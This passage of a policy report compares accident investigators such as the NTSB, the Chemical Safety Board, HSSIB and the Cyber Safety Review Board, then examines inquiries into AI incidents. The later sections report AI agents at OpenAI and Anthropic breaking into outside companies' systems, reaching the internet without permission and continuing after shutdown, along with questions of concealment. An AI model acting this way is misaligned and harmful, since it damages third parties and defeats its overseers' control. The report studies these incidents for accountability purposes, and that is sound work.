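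The Chemical Safety Board's legal design is close to the NTSB's. The President appoints its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and they must know about fields such as accident reconstruction and safety engineering, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* explains. The Clean Air Act, which established the board, lets it enter plants and issue subpoenas, and keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The board can send recommendations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. Each has 180 days to reply in writing, twice as long as the Transportation Secretary has to answer the NTSB.

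The CSB is much smaller, however, with fewer than 50 employees and about $14 million a year, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's funding. It also has no party system, so its staff have to learn how an unfamiliar plant works from documents and interviews during the investigation. A small agency probably needs outside specialists more than a large one does, but it has fewer people to supervise them.

The White House argues that the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told WTOP News that those agencies mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB can look at problems no rule covers, such as tired workers or a change of management. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the CSB attributed the leak to poor planning, poor communication between operators and deferred maintenance.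 A regulator could have fined DuPont for the leak without investigating why the maintenance was deferred.

### How the CSB faltered

To explain why the NTSB had succeeded and the CSB had struggled, Bennear points to the party system and leadership. On leadership, she quotes a statement from a 2014 House hearing about management failures and reprisals against whistleblowers at the CSB. The statement accused the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, of ignoring the board's collegial tradition and driving away "all the experienced investigators", leaving the agency unable to issue any recommendations. Moure-Eraso resigned in March 2015.

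The statement came from a dispute over whether he should keep his job, so "all" and "any" may be exaggerations. But such disputes do more damage at a small agency. Losing ten investigators would make some NTSB reports late, while the CSB might have to stop working on several disasters at once. The CSB fell years behind on its reports and cleared its backlog only around the end of 2023.

Bennear concluded that independence is "necessary, but not sufficient", and that relationships with industry and regulators are critical. The CSB broke down even though the law gave its members much the same protection as the NTSB's, which supports the point about independence.

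The point about relationships is harder to assess, because the chemical industry now wants to keep the board. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, told Bloomberg Government that it was lobbying the White House and Congress to save the board. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Chlorine Institute was "deeply concerned" by the plan to close it. Companies may value a board that explains accidents at their competitors' plants, or they may prefer an investigator that cannot fine them. Either way, the board won their support without giving them a place in its investigations.

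### Six attempts to close it

Both Trump administrations have proposed ending the CSB's funding in every budget, starting in 2017. Congress refused the first five requests. In January 2026 it approved $14 million for the rest of the fiscal year, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The administration made the sixth request three months later.

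The Clean Air Act established the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). As Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) points out, the President cannot disband it alone, so he has repeatedly asked Congress to stop funding it.

On 26 May 2026, an implosion at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day, while the House was considering a bill that would cut the board's budget to about $8.2 million. Former members and investigators warned that the cut would make it hard to investigate Longview thoroughly, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that the House Appropriations Committee voted for $14 million instead. Both chambers and the President still had to approve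 that figure.

An administration can also weaken the board without closing it. The CSB's budget has hardly changed since 2023, so inflation has reduced what it can do. A President who cannot get Congress to abolish a board can also decline to nominate anyone to it. Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'* reports that the congresswoman for Longview said in May that three of the CSB's five seats were vacant.

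In 2026, despite the threat of closure, the CSB publicly criticised the administration's plan to weaken federal rules on preventing chemical accidents, calling it "a significant step backwards". The White House had tried to close the board long before that, so the criticism cannot be the original reason for the threat. But a board that has to ask every year to be kept open has an obvious incentive to keep quiet.

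### England's health investigator

The British government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) in 2016 without passing a law, and it began work in April 2017. A bill to give it a legal basis failed because of the 2019 general election, as a Labour MP recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill (Fourteenth sitting)*. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2022, and HSIB's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), opened on 1 October 2023.

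HSSIB can investigate any patient safety incident linked to health care in England, public or private. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026), HSSIB's investigators can enter premises and demand documents, and the law prohibits unauthorised disclosure of the protected material they collect. Health staff call this the "safe space". A nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose could face action from her employer, her professional regulator and possibly the police, so she has at least as much reason as a pilot to say little to investigators.

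HSSIB is less separate from the government than the NTSB is. The Department of Health and Social Care sponsors it and also receives some of its recommendations. HSSIB's board has a chair, five non-executive directors and three executives, with backgrounds including health care, law, finance and IT, according to its *Our Board*.

Hospitals harm too many patients for one national body to investigate every case, so HSSIB often investigates one type of problem across many places. In September 2026, for example, it published its second report on people who go to emergency departments in a mental health crisis. They make up about 3% of attendances, some 504,000, and are three times as likely as other patients to stay for more than 12 hours. One organisation told investigators about a young person who waited six weeks. Staff sometimes disagreed over who was legally responsible for a patient, according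 to Mills & Reeve's *Mental Health Crisis Care* (2026).

Investigating a single death would probably not have revealed how common these delays are. Working by theme also lets investigators study hazards before they kill someone, as near misses do in aviation. But the recommendations tend to be vague. One of the report's two recommendations was for national minimum standards for emergency departments, which someone could at least check. The other was for work to keep these patients safe by addressing the report's findings, which ranged from staffing to data collection. It would be much harder to tell when that work was finished than whether a seaplane manufacturer had changed its manual.

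It is also less clear in healthcare than in aviation who should act on a recommendation. Most of the NTSB's aviation recommendations go to the FAA. HSSIB's *Patient safety investigations* shows that HSSIB and its predecessor have sent theirs to dozens of organisations, including professional colleges, medicines regulators and the prison service. The recommendations on mental health crises went to the health department and NHS England, the national body that runs the health service. The government's Health Bill would abolish NHS England.

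### The plan to move it into a regulator

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates and inspects health and care providers in England. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended making HSSIB a distinct branch of the CQC, according to Healthcare Management's *Streeting promises to 'streamline patient safety landscape'*. Dash found that so many organisations were conducting investigations that the health service had more recommendations than it could handle, and that there had been little tangible improvement. Ministers accepted the proposal and included it in the Health Bill in May 2026.

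The department had other reasons besides saving money. It argued that hospitals would pay more attention to a recommendation from their regulator, and that CQC inspectors would learn from people skilled at finding causes. The safe space would remain, and the CQC's other staff would generally have no access to protected material. The transfer would wait until the CQC, which had serious problems, had improved.

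The department had identified a real weakness, because investigators do not protect patients if their recommendations go unread. But hospitals pay attention to the CQC partly because it can prosecute them, and staff who know this may not be reassured that the investigators work in a separate part of the organisation.

In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, one MP argued that because the CQC has a duty to act on information it receives, witnesses might doubt that their evidence would stay protected. The CQC warned that it could end up arguing against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. Presumably its regulatory staff might ask a judge to release evidence that its investigators were trying to protect.

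The CQC has also received recommendations from the health investigators. After a merger, they would have been criticising their own management, as South Korea's investigators had to do after the crash at Muan. An amendment in the House of Commons would have put a separate, operationally independent committee in charge of the investigators (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*). That might have reduced the conflict of interest, but it would also have recreated much of the separate body that the bill was abolishing.

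The government dropped the plan in October 2026 after objections from patient safety managers, academics and MPs, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to say that the latest proposals would preserve HSSIB's legal status. According to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), the bill was still in the House of Lords in mid-November and still contained the transfer. HSSIB's position therefore depended on the government amending its own bill as promised.

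### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2022. Its job was to review significant cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. In early 2024 it had 15 members, all of whom had other jobs in government agencies or private companies. It could not compel anyone to give it evidence.

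The board's first report concerned a dangerous flaw that researchers had found in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. The second was about Lapsus$, a hacker group that extorted well-known companies. When the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on the board in January 2024, the board was working on its third review, of an intrusion into Microsoft's cloud services.

The three witnesses at the hearing agreed that the idea was worthwhile but disagreed about almost everything else. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, compared the board to an NTSB whose investigators were the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and an airline's chief revenue officer. She said the board's members were respected but had neither the time nor the freedom to investigate thoroughly (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*,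 hearing transcript, 2024).

Wheeler thought this showed in the first two reports. She summarised their advice as installing software updates and using better login checks, which her industry already knew. She thought it needed an account of each point at which an organisation's process had failed. The reports did have some use, though. Senator Jacky Rosen noted that a Federal Communications Commission task force had cited the Lapsus$ report when warning mobile phone companies about criminals taking over customers' numbers.

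John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose 80 member companies include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, said the members disagreed about who should sit on the board. Some valued security companies' knowledge of attacks around the world. Others feared that a few companies would use the board against competitors, or at least appear to. Members also questioned the choice of Lapsus$ as a subject, because the report was about a criminal group and repeated advice that others had already given.

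Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, was less worried about conflicts of interest. He argued that a board without any potential conflicts would be too disconnected from the systems it examined to do meaningful work. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside. This would have kept industry knowledge on the board without letting people with other employers dominate it.

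Herr's answer is better than excluding industry, but another option is the NTSB's practice of sending company engineers away before the analysis. The CSRB did almost the reverse by letting industry representatives help decide its conclusions, and it had no permanent investigators to question the companies concerned.

### The argument over subpoenas

The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to give the CSRB subpoena power. Wheeler supported this only if the board first became independent, because a subpoena from the existing board could let one company obtain a competitor's secrets or let government officials regulate indirectly. A lawyer had once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to contain an incident, and she thought that what companies chose to share often stopped well short of the real explanation.

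Miller called the request premature because the government was still writing the rules for a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. He also worried that subpoenas would damage the department's cooperative relationship with companies. He wanted Congress to keep whatever companies gave the board out of lawsuits, enforcement cases and freedom of information requests.

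Herr replied that mandatory reports were like labels on folders, while an investigation supplied the contents. The analogy is persuasive because a company can report an incident accurately before it understands the cause. Miller's request for confidentiality was also reasonable, but granting it would have been generous to companies if they could also choose what to hand over. The NTSB, by comparison, protects some evidence but has the power to demand the rest.

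### The Microsoft report

The CSRB's third report, published in April 2024, was much harsher than its first two. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board found that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

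The report therefore showed that a part-time board without subpoena power could criticise one of the largest companies in the world. It is weaker evidence that the board had solved its conflicts of interest, because some members worked for Microsoft's competitors, which might benefit from the criticism. The deputy chair was a Google executive, although another member took her place for this review. A harsh report on a company with no competitors on the board, or on the Department of Homeland Security itself, would have been stronger evidence.

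The board never faced that test. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered government networks, including the department's own, through a software update. It reviewed Log4j instead. There was a case for reviewing Log4j quickly, since the flaw was new and affected software everywhere. But the board still had not examined SolarWinds by the 2024 hearing, and a body inside a department is badly placed to explain why it has not investigated a failure involving that department.

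The board's lack of subpoena power may not have mattered much in the Microsoft case. The company cooperated, and the board still could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, because Microsoft did not know. But cooperation is easier to obtain when the victims include cabinet members. A smaller company facing lawsuits might have refused, and the board could not have forced it to cooperate.

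### Dismissal by memo

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. His stated reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources", and his memo did not name the CSRB, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the board lost its non-government members.

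Members of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) were dismissed while investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had entered the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. The Record reported in *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* that the department told dismissed members they were welcome to reapply. The memo shows no sign that anyone objected to the board's findings. The board appears to have been shut down as part of the wider dismissals, which is a poor way to end an investigation of a major foreign intrusion. Bills introduced in 2026 would create a new board for cyber and AI incidents.

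### Which differences mattered

The table compares the bodies with the NTSB on the features that most plausibly affected their fortunes.

| Feature | NTSB | CSB | HSSIB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time members | Yes | Yes | Executives only, with a non-executive majority on the board | No, all had other jobs |
| Power to demand evidence | Subpoena | Subpoena | Entry and demands for documents | None |
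| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Statute since 2023; its predecessor had none | Executive order |
| Participation by outsiders | Parties help establish facts, then leave | No party system | No party system | Industry representatives sat on the board |
| Protected evidence | Limits on releasing recordings; Board reports kept out of damages suits | Conclusions kept out of damages suits | Legal ban on unauthorised disclosure of protected material | No statute of its own |
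| Attempts to remove it | President dismissed two members | Six requests to end funding; Congress refused five and had not settled the sixth by June 2026 | Government proposed a merger, then withdrew it | Members dismissed in January 2025 |

The CSRB's legal basis best explains why one official could remove all its members with a memo. Closing the CSB requires Congress to act, and moving HSSIB required a bill. The bill gave opponents months to object, and they persuaded the government to change its mind. But a statute mainly protects a body from a government that does not want it. HSIB worked without one for more than six years because successive governments wanted it to.

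A statute also does not make an investigator's work good, since the CSB had one throughout its worst years. Of the three bodies, the CSB is formally the most like the NTSB, with the same kind of appointments and similar powers, so those features cannot explain why the NTSB has been the steadier agency. Bennear credits the party system and leadership, which may be right. The difference in size could also explain it, since the NTSB could lose as many people as the CSB employs and still have more than 350.

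Airlines fly a few common types of aircraft and answer to a single regulator, whereas thousands of chemical plants use different processes, and a lesson from a paper mill may mean little to a chlorine producer. HSSIB and the CSRB had a similar difficulty, because no single organisation could carry out most of what they recommended. Herr suggested requiring the two or three most important federal agencies to respond formally to the CSRB's reports. That would have been an easy improvement, but it would not have applied to the private companies that run most networks.

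Part-time membership probably contributed to the CSRB's thin early reports, but a part-time board also produced the Microsoft report. The effect of subpoena power is also difficult to evaluate from these cases. The NTSB has seldom used its subpoena power, but companies may cooperate because they know it could compel them. The CSRB's experience with Microsoft cannot show how often other companies would have withheld information.

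Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The CSB and HSSIB both have a statute, legal powers to obtain evidence, full-time investigators and some legal protection for their work, whereas the CSRB had none of these. If the CSRB had survived with a statute alone, or failed despite having subpoena power, we would know more about which feature mattered. Politics also affected the outcomes. The President who tried to close the CSB took office on the day the CSRB lost its members, and a different President might have left both alone.

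The cases also provide evidence about different outcomes. Survival is easy to observe, but a body can survive or be abolished regardless of whether it is useful. None of these histories shows how many explosions, medical errors or intrusions the investigators prevented.

Rail investigators in Europe would offer a better comparison. European Union law requires member states to have an independent body that investigates serious train accidents, so researchers could compare many investigators that work under similar rules but differ in size and in how they involve companies. They could measure how long each takes to finish a report and how often railways adopt its recommendations. But countries that pay for a well-staffed investigator probably also pay for safer railways, so researchers would have to study cases where a country changed its investigator and little else.

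## How AI incidents have been investigated so far

The NTSB has authority to investigate artificial intelligence (AI) that is driving a vehicle on a public road. No American safety investigator has the same authority over AI used for other purposes. When AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the companies that had built the agents chose the first outside investigators.

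### The Uber crash in Tempe

The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two completed investigations of self-driving vehicles and two open ones as of April 2026. One completed investigation concerned a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017. The other concerned an Uber test car that hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

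The crash left a far more detailed record than most. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber gave investigators data on the whole trip, from preparation at its depot through 39 minutes on public roads. At their request, it also provided a playback of the sensor recordings.

The NTSB used this to reconstruct the last ten seconds. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did so, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms. Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver had looked down towards her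 phone 23 times in the last three minutes.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department as parties to the investigation, and records that an NTSB investigator chaired a "vehicle automation" group. The party system therefore needed no redesign to handle software. Volvo, which had built the car, had a motive to question Uber's account because Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking.

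The Board adopted its report 20 months after the crash. It gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk. It made six recommendations:

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Require companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment; evaluate these assessments continually |
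| Arizona | Require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for crashes and inattentive drivers; have experts review each application |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same |
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system |

Listing the driver first among the causes is open to the same objection as the ranking of causes at Great Barrington. A person alone monitoring a car that nearly always drives itself tends to stop paying attention, and Uber had removed the second person who used to ride along.

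But the NTSB handled the software sensibly. It accepted that a system still under development would make mistakes, and asked what Uber had done to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. Uber had removed the second person from the car, disabled Volvo's safety systems, and rarely checked the video of its drivers. Investigators could establish all of this without expertise in machine learning.

### The Tesla and Waymo cases

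The NTSB also investigates crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but leave the driver responsible. In March 2026 it found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system.

Three months later, on 19 June, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. Tesla's head of AI wrote on social media on 22 June that the driver had overridden the self-driving system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The NTSB announced its investigation two days later, as Transport Topics reported.

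Data recovered from the car supported Tesla's account. The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), gave the same account of the accelerator and reported a speed above 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla could tell its side first because it had the data first, and for more than three weeks nobody outside could check its account against the NTSB's findings. The NTSB restricts public comment by parties to an investigation, but Tesla may not have been a party yet when the post appeared. It later became one, although it had lost that status in a 2018 case.

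The data also doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal. Engadget reported that he said he had passed out. By July he faced a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family had sued him and Tesla. The other party to the NTSB's investigation is the county sheriff's office. Local police are useful in a road crash investigation because they usually reach the scene first, but a driver facing prosecution has little reason to speak freely to an inquiry that includes them.

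The cars in the two Waymo cases had nobody in the driver's seat. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so this was a near miss.

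NHTSA was already investigating Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The January incident shows why a second investigator is useful. A software update may fix a car that fails to recognise a bus, but this car had stopped correctly and then proceeded because a human assistant made a mistake. An investigator can ask how Waymo trains its assistants, what they see on their screens and how long they have to answer.

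The drawback is that NTSB investigations are slow. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* estimated that the investigation would take 12 to 14 months. Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, expected 12 to 24 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The case was still open in September 2026. In November NHTSA opened a further query, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

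On 23 January 2026 another Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her, and she reported minor injuries (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026).

In both cases Waymo is the only party that understands the software. The other parties, the Austin school district and the Santa Monica police, are unlikely to spot a flaw in Waymo's explanation of its system. But investigators have some evidence that Waymo did not supply. The Austin bus carried its own cameras, and a school security camera recorded the Santa Monica collision.

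### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI investigated the incident itself and invited in researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. On 26 August the researchers published their findings and a full account of the terms they had worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra were METR staff, and Greenblatt, from Redwood, worked under contract to METR.

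OpenAI decided the inquiry would cover 26 June to 13 July. The two sides then agreed on seven questions: which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked to include the last question.

Agents had behaved in similar ways since May, and after 13 July they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, but the researchers could not examine either period. The terms also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

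### Six days on site

The researchers planned a single two-day visit but made three visits, totalling six days, because they kept finding that they had too little evidence.

The researchers began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI added about 200 more during that visit. On 3 August the researchers asked for much broader data but offered to proceed without it if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI accepted this offer because assembling the broader data would have taken much longer.

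After the second visit, the researchers warned in their draft that they probably had transcripts of only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked this with a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back. On the third visit they received more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They estimated that these covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the agents' shared message board. Greenblatt wrote later that this visit had greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

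OpenAI deserves credit for confirming a criticism of its disclosure and acting on it. But if it had stopped after the second visit, the public report would have been based on about a third of the evidence, and the researchers could only have added a caveat.

They also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. They did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

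### Redaction, money and future invitations

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some details of the main model's training. The researchers could mark where they had paraphrased or something was missing. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

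The researchers took no fee, but they accepted free credits to use OpenAI's models for their analysis. They valued the credits at about $400,000. This seems a minor conflict of interest, since the credits went into the investigation and the researchers could hardly have done it without them.

The investigators' need for future access is a bigger problem. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

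It was honest of them to publish this, and many investigators under the same pressure would not have. But readers can't tell which sentences were softened because of that pressure. The NTSB also has to stay on good terms with manufacturers, but it doesn't need an invitation from Boeing to investigate.

### AI models reading the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), so the three researchers could not have read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers found that the model had left a large amount of data out of one chart and, in another case, had reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make bad conduct look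 more innocent.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them and were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict, though OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to share its records with a competitor. Any future investigator, including a government one, will face the same problem. An investigation body could at least run two unrelated models on the same records and have people review the passages where the results differ.

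### Why the researchers called it a good precedent

Even so, Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own investigation was still going on, answered their questions during a very busy period, and shared more than a thousand transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. It also raised the limits on how fast they could use its models, because they could not otherwise have processed so much data.

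Those are good reasons to prefer this inquiry to none, and no law appears to have required OpenAI to open its records to these researchers. Jackson and Ford gave the company credit too, but objected that it had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. Cotra herself said that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer for this.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts in future cases to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, two kinds of access it did not get at OpenAI.

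### The same steps at the NTSB

The NTSB's Tempe investigation makes a fair comparison, because it also concerned a company testing software that was not ready.

| Step | NTSB in Tempe | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the inquiry | The NTSB decided to investigate | OpenAI invited the researchers |
| Setting the scope | The NTSB, which included the company's management and the state's oversight | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions |
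| Controlling the evidence | Uber supplied the data, and the NTSB could have subpoenaed it | OpenAI chose what to share |
| Analysing it | NTSB staff, after the parties had left | The three researchers, relying heavily on an OpenAI model |
| Company's influence on the text | Uber could correct draft facts and file a public submission | OpenAI could redact non-public information and comment on whole drafts |
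| Publishing | The NTSB, with a public docket of evidence | METR, after OpenAI's redactions and on the same day as OpenAI's own report |
| Recommendations | Six, to four recipients | None; safeguards and fixes were out of scope |
| Time from the event to the report | 20 months | About six weeks |

Both investigations depended on the company's data and on the company's help in interpreting it. Legal powers would have mattered on 3 August, when the researchers asked for broader data and had to accept OpenAI's answer. Even with those powers, the researchers would have depended on OpenAI's data and help.

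METR does better in the last row of the table. AI companies release new models every few months, so a report that took 20 months would describe systems no longer in use. The NTSB partly solves this problem by issuing preliminary reports and urgent recommendations. An AI investigator could do the same, publishing the basic facts within weeks, as METR did, and then continuing to work on the causes.

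The comparison is also a little unfair to METR, which never claimed to be doing the NTSB's job. Its researchers set out to explain how the agents behaved, and they did so in detail. The problem is that no one independent was responsible for investigating the rest.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own incidents

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 test sessions in July 2026. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during security tests. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in sessions that its first review had missed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

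This record partly supports self-investigation. No outsider could have searched 141,006 private test sessions that quickly. Anthropic also published a result that embarrassed it, then corrected its own count.

But Anthropic also judged how serious its own incidents were. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the company was "less concerned" about the fourth than about the other three, partly because the model had tried several times to abandon the task before attacking. The model had still obtained administrator access to a stranger's machine and viewed someone's personal information, so the machine's owner might have ranked the incident differently.

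According to SC Media, all four break-ins happened in tests built by another company, Irregular, and the models had been told they had no internet access. An independent investigator would ask which company was responsible for checking that this was true.

Some companies disclose less. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters did (The Straits Times). When disclosure is voluntary, the company that looks hardest for incidents and publishes the most may appear to have the worst record.

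Anthropic asked METR to investigate all four break-ins, on broader terms than OpenAI had offered. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees had permission to share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. No findings seem to have appeared by early December.

Two other recent METR reports on Anthropic, neither of them an incident inquiry, show how much such terms vary. Anthropic could have vetoed the short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic then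 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

A right to disclose redactions is valuable because readers can then see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the conclusions. An investigation body with its own legal powers could see trade secrets without publishing them, and the company would not decide what counted as a secret.

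### Inquiries by the Senate, the FTC and the states

By November 2026 several public authorities were also looking into the Hugging Face incident. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the FTC and a Senate subcommittee. The attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Alabama and California had each begun an inquiry, and a group of states was acting jointly.

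Unlike METR, these authorities can investigate without OpenAI's invitation, but none of them is a safety investigation body. The FTC and the attorneys general enforce the law, so they will want to know whether OpenAI broke it. Senators write laws but also run for office, so a hearing that embarrasses a well-known company can benefit them even if it does not find the cause of the incident.

After the imagined derailment, rules would determine which federal agency goes first and when the police take over. No similar rules put anyone in charge of the evidence in this case, so OpenAI's engineers may have to give the same account to several authorities, each with its own lawyers and priorities.

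The engineers also lack the protection that NTSB witnesses have. NTSB accident reports cannot be used in damages suits, but that bar does not cover METR's report. If an OpenAI researcher spoke openly to METR in August, someone suing the company could quote those statements, so the researcher may be more guarded next time.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues object to how companies, and many of the authorities investigating them, describe the incident. They argue that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" (pursuing goals the developers did not intend) make it sound as if the software acted on its own. In their view, people set the goals and the limits, and the incident was a conventional failure of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible. An investigation that starts by asking why the model misbehaved may therefore help the company defend itself.

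Their evidence is a timeline of 64 days, drawn from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but did not shut them down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert revealed a more serious compromise |
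| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after partial fixes |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible |
| 23–25 July | It shut down the research models, then stopped training and running them |
| 29 July | It found one version still running |

The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry support this criticism. The first warning came a month before the period OpenAI had set. None of the seven questions were about who had decided to continue after the June alert or to resume in July, so the researchers could have answered them all fully without explaining either decision.

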